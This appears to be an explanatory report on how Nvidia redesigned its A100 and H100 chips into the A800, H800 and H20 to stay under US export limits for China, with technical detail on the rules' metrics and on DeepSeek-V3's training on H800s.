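# Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20: AI chips redesigned to fit under US export limits

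## The parts of an AI chip and what the export rules measure

The A800, H800 and H20 are artificial intelligence (AI) chips that the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. Each is a weaker version of another Nvidia chip. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China AI chips whose specifications reach set limits, and Nvidia designed all three to stay below the limits in force at the time. The A800 and H800 had slower links to other chips than the originals did. In October 2023 the US government changed the rules so that slower links no longer exempted a chip from the licence requirement, and Nvidia followed with the H20, which had far less computing power.

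Nvidia and the US government both had strong reasons to persist. China had supplied as much as a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from data-centre chips, Fortune (2024) reported. The US government feared the chips' other uses. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules and grants licences, published the first general limits, it listed weapons design, military decision-making and mass surveillance among the uses it wanted to hinder (BIS, 2022). BIS wrote its limits as numbers, so chip makers could tell exactly how far to cut a chip's specifications. The history of these chips is therefore the main evidence on whether numerical limits can work.

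### Four quantities

The chips in this report are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built for video games and carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, and H100, which began shipping in autumn 2022, are the baseline for all the later cases. Four properties of these chips matter here.

Peak computing rate is the number of operations a chip can perform each second when every part of it is busy. The rate depends on the precision of the numbers involved, meaning how many bits the chip uses to hold each one. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact but need less circuitry, so the chip can process more of them per second. According to Nvidia (2020), the A100 has a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 1,248 trillion on 4-bit numbers.

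Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange with other chips each second. Nvidia's fast direct connection between its GPUs is called NVLink. An A100 has twelve NVLink links, each carrying 25 gigabytes per second in each direction, for a total of 600 gigabytes per second counting both directions.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its own memory each second. It doesn't include data exchanged with other chips. The memory sits beside the processor in the same package.

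Die area is the size of the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. It has no direct effect on what a user can do with a chip, but it matters for the export rules because in October 2023 BIS began to consider computing power per square millimetre as well as total computing power.

Training, the computation that produces a model, depends mostly on the first two quantities. Developers of large models spread the work over hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Each chip processes a share of the data or holds a slice of the model, and the chips must pool their results before the next step can begin. A chip with a slow link spends more of its time waiting, unless programmers can arrange for it to compute while the data is in transit. Nvidia says on its H100 product page that NVLink, its link between chips, and the network between servers together make clusters scale efficiently. According to Nvidia's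 A100 page, 2,048 A100s trained BERT, an older language model, in under a minute.

Inference, the computation that runs a finished model, depends more on memory bandwidth, at least when a language model is writing text. The model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits takes up 60 gigabytes. An A100 that reads 2,039 gigabytes per second needs about 29 milliseconds to read them once, so it can write at most about 34 tokens per second for a single user. The arithmetic for each token, about 60 billion operations, would take the same chip only a fifth of a millisecond. Faster memory would therefore increase this user's output speed in direct proportion, while more computing power would barely change it.

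The split is rough. Computing rate matters more when an operator serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. It also matters more when the chip is processing a long prompt before producing the first token. Big models need several chips for inference, so the links between them matter too. Still, a chip can be poor for training and good for inference, or the other way round, depending on which of its properties the maker has cut.

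The table gives baseline figures for the versions of both chips that plug into Nvidia's own multi-GPU server boards. The H100's die area comes from *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, a comparison of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs by the hardware news site Wccftech. The other figures come from Nvidia. The next part explains the last row.

| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 |
|---|---|---|
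| Peak 16-bit rate, trillion operations per second | 312 | about 989 |
| NVLink bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 600 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 2,039 | 3,350 |
| Die area, square millimetres | 826 | 814 |
| Total processing performance | 4,992 | about 15,800 |

### Total processing performance

A regulator who wants to cap computing rate has to choose a precision at which to cap it, and any single choice leaves a gap. A cap on 16-bit arithmetic would not touch a chip built to excel at 8 bits. BIS avoided the choice by multiplying the rate by the length of the numbers:

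Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation, taking whichever precision gives the highest result.

For the A100 at 16 bits, this is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The result is the same at 8 bits (624 × 8) and 4 bits (1,248 × 4), because the chip's rate doubles each time the numbers halve in length. The instruction to take the highest result matters when the product varies with the length of the numbers. On the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations use, the A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations per second, which gives a product of only 1,248, but the chip's status depends on the higher figure of 4,992.

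Calculating the H100's TPP takes one more step, because Nvidia advertises a higher speed than the one used in the calculation. Its product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a figure that Spheron, a vendor of computing services, labels "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut for models in which many parameters are zero. If at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, the hardware can skip them and finish in half the time. Nvidia reported almost no loss of accuracy when it pruned finished models this way for inference, but in 2020 it still described using sparsity to speed up training as a subject for research. The H100's speed for ordinary arithmetic, called dense because it skips nothing, is half the advertised figure, or about 989 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the A100's, on a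 slightly smaller die.

The October 2023 rule introduced the name "total processing performance", but the 2022 rule already used the same measure, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The 2022 rule set its limit for computing power at 4,800, alongside a limit on the interconnect. BIS gave the example of a chip reaching 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Under the technical notes to the rule, only the dense rate counts if a chip handles both sparse and dense arithmetic; without that provision, the A100 would have scored 9,984. The rate is the theoretical maximum with all units running, which BIS assumes to be "the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure".

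The limit therefore applies to the figures on a product's data sheet, so an exporter, a customs officer or a rival can classify a chip in a minute without laboratory tests. But TPP does not measure how much of the peak performance a real program reaches, which depends on the memory, the links and the software.

The 2022 rules did not limit memory bandwidth. The TPP formula doesn't include it, and BIS excluded traffic with "volatile memories", the kind that GPUs use, from the interconnect limit. Nvidia's first A100 had 40 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1,555 gigabytes per second, and the later 80-gigabyte version reached 2,039. The later version can write text nearly a third faster by the calculation above, but both versions have a TPP of 4,992.

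A maker can also change these numbers without designing a new chip, by leaving parts of an existing design unused. The full A100 design has 128 processor blocks and room for six stacks of memory, but the A100 as sold uses 108 blocks and five stacks. Chip companies routinely do this, partly so they can sell dies with small defects. They can use the same method to keep a product within legal limits.

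### What it means to need a licence

US export law restricts exports by buyer, by use and by type of good. The best-known control on buyers is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other parties to which exporters may not ship many kinds of goods without a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the first Trump administration mostly listed particular Chinese firms, such as Huawei, and the Biden administration then strengthened controls on whole classes of technology for all of China. The limits on AI chips belong to the later approach. They are set out in entry 3A090 of the US control list, and any chip that meets the entry's description needs a licence for export to China, whoever the buyer is.

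A licence requirement allows exports that BIS approves. The exporter applies to BIS and describes the goods, the customer and the purpose. In practice, the outcome depends on the policy under which BIS reviews the application. BIS may weigh each case on its merits or start from a presumption of approval. For chips in 3A090 bound for China, the 2022 rule set a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses unless the applicant gives a strong enough reason to approve. BIS made an exception for manufacturing equipment going to plants in China that American and allied companies own, but not for the chips. Nvidia's experience suggests that the presumption was firm. In February 2024, about sixteen months after the rule, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the government had not granted the company a licence to ship restricted products to China, according to Fortune. By then Nvidia was shipping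 alternatives that did not need a licence.

BIS placed chips below the limit in another entry, which starts at 8 trillion operations per second and carries only anti-terrorism controls. Those controls require a licence for destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea, but not for China. A seller could ship any number of these chips to China as long as it checked that the customer was not on the Entity List and that the chips were not going into a Chinese supercomputer.

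The rule therefore worked as a sharp threshold. Two chips could differ by one per cent in a specification, and so be interchangeable to any customer, yet one could be sold throughout China while the other was almost unsaleable there. Under a gradual control, such as a quota that shrank as performance rose, a small reduction would have given a chipmaker slightly more access to the Chinese market. Under the threshold, a chipmaker gained nearly all of that access with the last small reduction that took a chip below the line, and gained no more by reducing it further.

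### The letters of August 2022

The US government first restricted the A100 and H100 before these limits became public law. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence, effective immediately, to export either chip to China, including Hong Kong, or to Russia. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified this as an "is informed" letter, which BIS rarely used. Under a section of the export regulations on military end uses, BIS can require a licence without publishing a rule by notifying a single company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk of reaching a foreign military. The government made no formal announcement, as McGregor (2022) noted in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* in Fortune, and the news came out through the companies. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, said it also had orders to stop shipping its top AI chip, the MI250,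 to China but could still sell the older MI100 there.

Nvidia (2022) set out the terms in its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The requirement covered the two named chips, any system containing them, and any future Nvidia chip with "both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O performance" at or above thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". I/O means input and output, which here refers to the interconnect. The requirement did not set a threshold for memory bandwidth either. The October rule took the same basic form, setting a threshold for each of two specifications and covering only chips that reached both.

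Two days before the letter, Nvidia had given investors a quarterly forecast that included about $400 million of possible sales to China, which the new requirement might now block. That was roughly a tenth of its data-centre revenue in the previous quarter, which Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) gives as $3.8 billion. Nvidia also warned that it might struggle to finish the H100 on time because part of the development work took place in China. Within days, the government allowed the exports needed to develop the H100 and let Nvidia fill orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year, but sales to Chinese customers still required a licence.

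In the same filing, Nvidia said it would try to meet those customers' needs with products "not subject to the new license requirement". Tom's Hardware suggested the A30, a considerably slower GPU already on sale, as one candidate. It thought even a cut-down H100 would probably outpace the A100, and so need a licence, unless Nvidia deliberately lowered its performance. BIS issued its general rule before the quarter closed at the end of October. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* attributed a decline in revenue to the restrictions, but said sales of alternative products into China had largely offset it.

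## The A800: a slower link between chips

The A800, one of the alternatives Nvidia offered its Chinese customers, was an A100 with a slower NVLink. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, broke the news for Reuters in early November, after Chinese server makers had begun advertising the chip. Nvidia then confirmed the news and said that the A800 "went into production in Q3". Nvidia's third quarter ended in October, so production began no more than about nine weeks after the government's letter of 26 August. AI chips normally take years to develop, but the A800 took much less time because BIS's limit had two conditions and Nvidia could bring a finished A100 below one of them.

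### Two conditions joined by "and"

The Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 3A090 to the control list with effect from 21 October 2022. The entry covered a chip only if both of these statements were true:

- The chip has, or is programmable to have, a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The total counts both directions and all inputs and outputs, except traffic with volatile memory (working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off).
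- The chip's TPP, as BIS later named the measure, is 4,800 or more.

BIS wrote the second condition to stop anyone from avoiding it with an unusual kind of processor. A chip could reach 4,800 with ordinary digital processors, with digital units such as artificial neurons, with analog units (for which the rule set the multiplier at 8), or with any mixture whose scores added up to the limit. The weakness was that the entry covered only chips that met both conditions. A chip with a transfer rate of 599 gigabytes per second was therefore exempt from the entry whatever its computing power, as was a chip that scored 4,799, however fast its links were.

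The A100's computing power score was 4,992, which was 4 per cent above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia could have complied without slowing NVLink by switching off five of the chip's 108 processor blocks, which would have lowered the score to about 4,760. Faster chips would have had to lose a larger share of their computing power, more than two-thirds in the case of the H100, which scored about 15,800. Slowing the links worked for both chips, and would have worked for any later chip, because the rule set no ceiling on the computing power of a chip with slow enough links.

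### Why BIS limited the links at all

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, explained the rule to industry on 13 October. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) said the restrictions applied only to chips that passed a very high performance threshold and were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". The government was worried about what such chips could do in large numbers. Kendler described the AI capabilities that concerned it as "facilitated by supercomputing", and the rule cited China's rapid progress towards exascale machines, which perform a billion billion operations per second. BIS had already acted over Chinese supercomputers in 2015, when it put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List because it believed their machines served work on nuclear explosives.

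A supercomputer has many processors working on one problem, and its speed is limited by how fast they can exchange results. Clarke, in *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, gives this as the reason for testing a chip's input and output bandwidth. Large AI models also need fast communication between chips, as Taipei Times (2023) noted in a Reuters report. On this reasoning, a chip that is fast on its own is still poorly suited to a supercomputer if its links are slow.

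The double condition also kept the rule narrow, as BIS wanted. Kendler said officials had targeted only the items of greatest concern, to disrupt commerce as little as possible. A limit on computing power alone would have covered fast processors that nobody links together in large numbers, such as those in some gaming cards, and a limit on link speed alone would have covered network switches, which move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. But Kendler also cited the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who had said a month earlier that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The A800 showed how hard it was to protect both commerce and that lead, because a rule narrow enough to exempt ordinary products also exempted a chip with all the computing power of an A100.

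BIS also had a separate control on chips bound for Chinese supercomputers. Kendler described such a supercomputer as a machine capable of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers within a set physical volume. An A800 performs at most 19.5 trillion such operations per second, so reaching the threshold would take more than 5,000 A800s within that volume. A company could train a large model without reaching the threshold by using fewer chips or spreading them over a larger space.

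### What Nvidia cut

Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a server maker's guide to the chip, calls the speed of NVLink "the only difference between the A100 and A800". The A800 still performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is still 4,992, and its memory bandwidth is also unchanged. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 lists 432 tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic for AI. That is four for each of the A100's 108 processor blocks, so Nvidia had not switched off any that the A100 uses.

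The A100's NVLink bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second is the sum of twelve links of 50 each, according to slides from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory. Switching off a link therefore lowers the total by 50. The A800's 400 gigabytes per second equals the bandwidth of eight links.

The rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs, however, including its PCIe interface, the standard connection between a computer's main processor and its add-in cards. Nvidia lists the A100's PCIe bandwidth as 64 gigabytes per second, and Lenovo Press gives the same figure for the A800. Adding PCIe to NVLink brings the total to 664 gigabytes per second for the A100 and 464 for the A800, compared with the limit of 600.

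| | A100 (80 GB) | A800 (80 GB) | October 2022 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing score (TPP) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 |
| NVLink, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | part of the total |
| PCIe, gigabytes per second | 64 | 64 | part of the total |
| Total transfer rate, gigabytes per second | 664 | 464 | 600 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 2,039 | 2,039 | none |
| Licence needed for China | yes | no | |

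Because PCIe counts toward the limit, eleven links would have been too many. The total would have been 614 gigabytes per second, although NVLink alone would have been under the limit at 550. Ten links would have brought the total to 564, which complies, so Nvidia gave up two more links than the October rule required. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that Nvidia was saving a version with 500 gigabytes per second for the following year. Nvidia may also have left a margin out of caution. It had described the thresholds in the August letter only as "roughly equivalent to the A100", and it may have settled the A800's design before BIS published exact numbers in October.

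### "Programmable to have"

The first condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated transfer rate. If it had covered only chips that already had that rate, Nvidia could have sold ordinary A100s with a software setting that limited NVLink to 400 gigabytes per second, and any buyer who found out how to change the setting would have had a full A100. Because the rule also covered chips that software could restore to 600 gigabytes per second, Nvidia had to make the cut permanent.

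Nvidia's public statement followed this wording closely. It said the A800 meets the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". In the version it gave AI Business for *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, Nvidia added that the hardware itself ensures this. HotHardware questioned whether Chinese buyers might "overclock" the chip back to the speed of an A100, and guessed that Nvidia had installed something like the lock it had used to make some gaming cards worse at mining cryptocurrency.

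Gregory Allen, who directs an AI research centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, later described the method to Congress. According to Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, Nvidia blew fuses on A100 chips to lower their interconnect speed. A fuse is a tiny conductor inside the chip that the maker can burn through after manufacture, which permanently changes how the circuit behaves and cannot be reversed by software. Nvidia already had the equipment to modify finished chips this way, because it designs them to tolerate manufacturing defects, and the same equipment could turn an A100 into an A800.

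Allen's testimony suggests that BIS officials underestimated how fast a chipmaker can alter an existing product. Government sources told Allen that officials had considered a chip that passed one threshold and stayed below the other, but assumed Nvidia would need the usual several years to develop it. In the meantime, they thought, Chinese customers would have to make do with the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. If they had been right, requiring a chip to pass both thresholds would have done little harm, because BIS could have revised the limits before the new chip arrived. Allen's sources are anonymous and were speaking after the policy had failed, but their account fits the dates.

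The wording about programming forced Nvidia to make a change that buyers could not undo. Tampering remained a concern after the A800. In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company had reconfigured its next products for China in a way that was "not software hackable in any way", according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

### What the slower link cost

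The A800 should perform exactly like an A100 on a job that fits on one chip, because no data crosses NVLink. Such jobs include running many finished models and training small ones. Techyes (2022), citing the Wall Street Journal, similarly reported that the A800 would be as good as the A100 for simple tasks but significantly less effective as part of a supercomputer. Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Lee that the new chip looked like "a repackaged A100" but that the slower link was a clear downgrade for data centres where thousands of chips work together.

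A year later, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave a very different assessment in *Wafer Wars*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that the 2022 test had let companies trim bandwidth slightly "while maintaining near identical performance in actual AI applications", and named the A800 and H800 as examples.

A transfer that takes one second over the A100's NVLink takes one and a half seconds over the A800's. How much this slows a whole training run depends on how much of the time the chips spend waiting for transfers. If A100s spend a tenth of each step waiting on NVLink, the same step takes 5 per cent longer on A800s. If they spend two-fifths of it waiting, the step takes 20 per cent longer. The slowdown could reach 50 per cent only if the chips did nothing but exchange data, and it shrinks towards zero if programmers have the chips compute while the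 data is moving.

NVLink connects the GPUs inside one server, or just two of them when the A800 comes as a plug-in card. Traffic between servers goes through network adapters, which usually connect over PCIe, and Nvidia left PCIe at full speed. The cut therefore slowed the connections within each server, but not those between servers. Developers of large models tend to place the heaviest exchanges within servers, and a delay in one server can hold up all the others. A large cluster of A800s was therefore worse than one of A100s, but the loss was probably much smaller than the one-third reduction in NVLink bandwidth suggests. Similarly, the later H800 lost more than half of its link speed, but industry experts estimated that it would take 10 to 30 per cent longer on some AI tasks than Nvidia's fastest chips, The Japan Times (2023) reported.

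### Orders

The Chinese companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023, at a cost of $1 billion, Malay Mail (2023) reported in August of that year, citing the Financial Times. That is about $10,000 per chip. The four companies had also ordered $4 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs for 2024. Data Center Dynamics (2023) attributed the rush partly to stockpiling by buyers who feared that Washington would soon ban the A800 too. Nvidia played down the orders, saying that internet companies spend billions on data-centre equipment every year and often order many months ahead, according to Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*.

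The total number sold is uncertain. Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s combined. Allen found no exact sales figures, but noted that Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year to the end of October 2023, including other products. At the reported price, 100,000 A800s would account for about a ninth of that.

The government said little in public while these sales went on. In November 2022 the Commerce Department declined to comment on the A800, and Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the department beforehand. Former officials told Allen it was clear inside the government by December 2022 that continued sales of the redesigned chips would defeat the purpose of the policy. Ten months later, BIS announced new limits that no longer exempted chips with slow links.

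The new limits were due to take effect in mid-November 2023. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of the 2024 orders before then, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). On 24 October, however, Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied the limits immediately to several of its products, including the A800. Lenovo marked its A800 products as withdrawn two days later.

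## The H800: the same cut on a much faster chip

The A800 had been on sale for about four months when Nvidia slowed the links on its next chip too. On 21 March, Nellis and Lee (2023) reported in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* that Nvidia had modified the H100 into a version it could legally sell to Chinese customers. Nvidia confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800, according to Data Center Dynamics. In early May, however, it was still not shipping the chip in large numbers, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2023).

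Sales ended on 23 October, when the government applied its new limits to the H800 and A800 with immediate effect, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia had been able to sell the H800 without needing an export licence for about seven months, and had shipped it in volume for less than six.

### Three times the A800's computing score

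Both the A800 and the H800 relied on the October 2022 rule's exemption for chips with slow links. The A800's computing score was only 4 per cent above the rule's limit, while the H800's was more than three times the limit.

According to Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPUs*, the H800 differs from the H100 only in NVLink speed and in its performance on 64-bit numbers. Figures from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its V3 model on H800s, support this. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each chip sustained 432 trillion operations per second during training, or 43.73 per cent of its 16-bit peak. That puts the peak at about 988 trillion, practically the same as the H100's 989 trillion.

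The table compares the versions that plug into Nvidia's own server boards. The memory bandwidth shown for the H800 is the H100's figure, because Lenovo lists no difference between the two.

| | A800 | H100 | H800 | October 2022 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit rate, trillion operations per second | 312 | about 989 | about 988 | none |
| Computing score (TPP) | 4,992 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
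| NVLink, gigabytes per second | 400 | 900 | 400 | part of the total |
| PCIe, gigabytes per second | 64 | 128 | 128 | part of the total |
| Total transfer rate, gigabytes per second | 464 | 1,028 | 528 | 600 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 2,039 | 3,350 | 3,350 | none |

The H800 plug-in card that Lenovo sold was slower, as was the H100 card. Lenovo's card had a dense 16-bit rate of about 756 trillion operations per second, half the 1,513 trillion that Lenovo lists with sparsity, and a memory bandwidth of about 2,000 gigabytes per second. Even this card had a TPP of about 12,100, two and a half times the limit.

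The H800 had the same NVLink bandwidth as the A800 but more than three times the computing power, so the link was more likely to limit its speed. Suppose an A800 spends 80 seconds of a job computing and then 20 seconds moving data over NVLink. An H800 would compute for about 25 seconds but still need 20 to move the data, for a total of about 45. An H100 would also compute for about 25 seconds but need only about 9 to move the data, for a total of about 34. On this job, the H800 would take about a third longer than the H100 but still be more than twice as fast as the A800.

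Chinese buyers could therefore expect a large improvement from the new chip despite its restricted link. In April 2023, Tencent estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time for its largest AI model from 11 days to four, Taipei Times reported.

### Early reports of 300 gigabytes per second

Nvidia would not disclose how the H800 differed from the H100, and the first press reports understated its link speed. A chip industry source in China told Reuters that the H800's transfer rate was about half that of the flagship H100. Data Center Dynamics took this to mean around 300 gigabytes per second. TechPowerUp gave the same figure, treating it as half of the 600 gigabytes per second available on the H100's plug-in card. But the flagship H100 transfers 900 gigabytes per second, so half would have been 450.

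The correct figure is 400 gigabytes per second. Reuters later saw a specification sheet that listed 400 for the H800 and 900 for the H100, and Zhao and colleagues give the same two numbers for the chips DeepSeek used. Lenovo also lists 400 for the plug-in card. The server-board version lost 56 per cent of its NVLink bandwidth, while the card lost a third, the same share as the A800.

PCIe used 128 gigabytes per second of the H800's permitted total bandwidth, twice as much as on the A800, so Nvidia had to keep NVLink under 472.

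### The cut to 64-bit arithmetic

Nvidia also removed nearly all of the H800's ability to calculate with 64-bit numbers, which it had not done to the A800. A reseller, Integral System, lists the H100 card at 24 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 51 trillion with its tensor cores, and the H800 card at 0.8 trillion with or without them. This cut did not affect the chip's status under entry 3A090, because even at 51 trillion operations per second, the card's 64-bit score would be only 3,264 (51 × 64), far below its score on shorter numbers.

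Zhao and colleagues attribute the cut to regulatory compliance without naming a regulation. The separate control on chips for Chinese supercomputers is a likely candidate. It would take about 2,000 H100 cards to reach that control's threshold of 100 petaflops, compared with 125,000 H800 cards. The cut made the H800 a poor chip for simulations that need high-precision numbers, but made almost no difference to developers of language models, who mostly use 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

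### What industry expected in 2023

Industry experts told Reuters in May 2023 that they expected some AI tasks to take 10 to 30 per cent longer on the H800, and that some costs could double. Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a start-up that helped AI models run on limited hardware, gave the same range. He thought developers could get around the limit with better algorithms and did not expect it to be a barrier for perhaps ten years. An anonymous industry source said that even if training took twice as long and cost $20 million instead of $10 million, Alibaba or Baidu could easily afford it.

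These were estimates for a chip that few people had yet used, and they depended on the kinds of models developers would build. Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software company Anyscale, said the restriction would have had much more impact if models had kept growing as the industry once expected. By 2023 researchers were working on smaller models that needed fewer chips and less communication. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, expected the gap between Chinese and other customers to "grow quickly over time" because training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months.

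Dally's argument has some merit. The rule set an absolute limit on the transfer rate, so each new generation would have had to give up a larger share of its link speed. Zhao and colleagues cite a later Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72, whose chips can each send 900 gigabytes per second, or 1,800 counting both directions. A version limited to 400 in both directions combined would have lost 78 per cent of its link speed but could have kept all its computing power.

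### DeepSeek-V3's chips, hours and cost

The best-documented use of the H800 is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model outperformed other open models and was comparable to leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, eight per server.

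V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. This design accounts for much of V3's low cost, and it would have saved computation on any chip.

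| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on instructions and preferences | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

On 2,048 chips, the total comes to about 57 days. The GPU-hours are consistent with DeepSeek's other figures. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens require 3.7 trillion trillion operations. Dividing that by the GPU-hours of main training gives about 386 trillion operations per second for each chip, and Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion by the stricter of their two ways of counting. Both papers come from DeepSeek, so the match is not independent confirmation.

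The $5.576 million is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. According to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning such a cluster. The network alone for 2,048 GPUs would cost about $9 million, based on Zhao and colleagues' estimate of $4,390 per connected chip. DeepSeek also trained V3 to reason partly on output from a model in its R1 series, whose development is a separate expense. The figure therefore covers only V3's final training, and a company starting from nothing would have to spend far more to produce the same model.

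### How DeepSeek worked around the slow links

Tensor parallelism, one way to split a large model among chips, divides the calculations within each layer. The chips must exchange partial results at every layer, which makes heavy use of NVLink. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient at the H800's reduced link speed. The team therefore had to fit more of the model on each chip, and it saved memory by storing some values in fewer bits and recalculating others when needed.

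DeepSeek instead placed different layers on different chips, which is called pipeline parallelism, and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. This removed the exchanges within layers but created another kind of traffic. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, the model selects eight of 256 experts for each token. The token's data must travel to the chips that hold those experts, and the results must travel back.

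Within a server, the data moves over NVLink, which on the H800 carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction in theory and about 160 in practice. Between servers, it moves over InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. DeepSeek gave each server eight InfiniBand adapters, one per chip, partly to make up for the slower NVLink.

**Limiting the number of servers.** If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, the chip would send eight copies of the data over InfiniBand, the slower network. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The software adds up the scores of the best-matching experts in each server, picks the four servers with the highest sums, and chooses the eight experts from those. The chip then sends one copy to each chosen server, and NVLink carries it to the right chips inside. For a batch of 4,096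 tokens on one chip, the limit cuts the longest sending time from about 4.7 milliseconds to about 2.3 at the full InfiniBand speed, if each token's data takes up about 7 kilobytes.

The size was 7 kilobytes because DeepSeek also sent the data to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic compared with 16 bits. It kept 16 bits for the results coming back, where accuracy mattered more.

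**Computing while data is in transit.** Even so, communication between servers took about as long as computation. Doing one and then the other would have left the chips waiting about half the time, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to run the two together. Training involves a forward pass, in which the model processes text, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. DualPipe pairs a piece of the forward pass on one batch with a piece of the backward pass on another. It splits each piece into stages of computing and sending, and arranges them so that one batch's data travels while the chip computes on the other.

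According to the technical report, DualPipe completely hid the communication between experts. It needs two copies of the parameters on the chips, but this takes little extra memory because DeepSeek spread the experts across many chips. DualPipe can hide all the communication only if sending takes no longer than computing. If the links had been half as fast, sending would have taken twice as long as computing, and DualPipe could have hidden only half of it.

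DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks, or 15 per cent, to handle moving data between GPUs. These blocks bundled data bound for the same server, passed it between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up the results that came back and converted them between number formats. Their tensor cores did no computing for the model in the meantime. The engineers also wrote low-level instructions to keep the traffic from slowing down the other 112 blocks.

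Better software has since reduced this overhead. A later Nvidia library can use the full NVLink bandwidth of chips in the H100's family with only eight blocks, according to Nvidia's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel*.

DeepSeek also runs the finished model on H800s, where the links between chips can directly limit its speed. For the stage that generates text, the smallest deployment described in the technical report uses 320 chips, each holding one expert. Each chip reads only a small part of the model, so memory bandwidth matters less. Zhao and colleagues calculate that InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second would cap output at about 67 tokens per second for each user, even if everything else worked perfectly. With links of 900 gigabytes per second among all the chips, as in the GB200 NVL72, the theoretical cap would be about 1,200.

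### Slow links or too few chips

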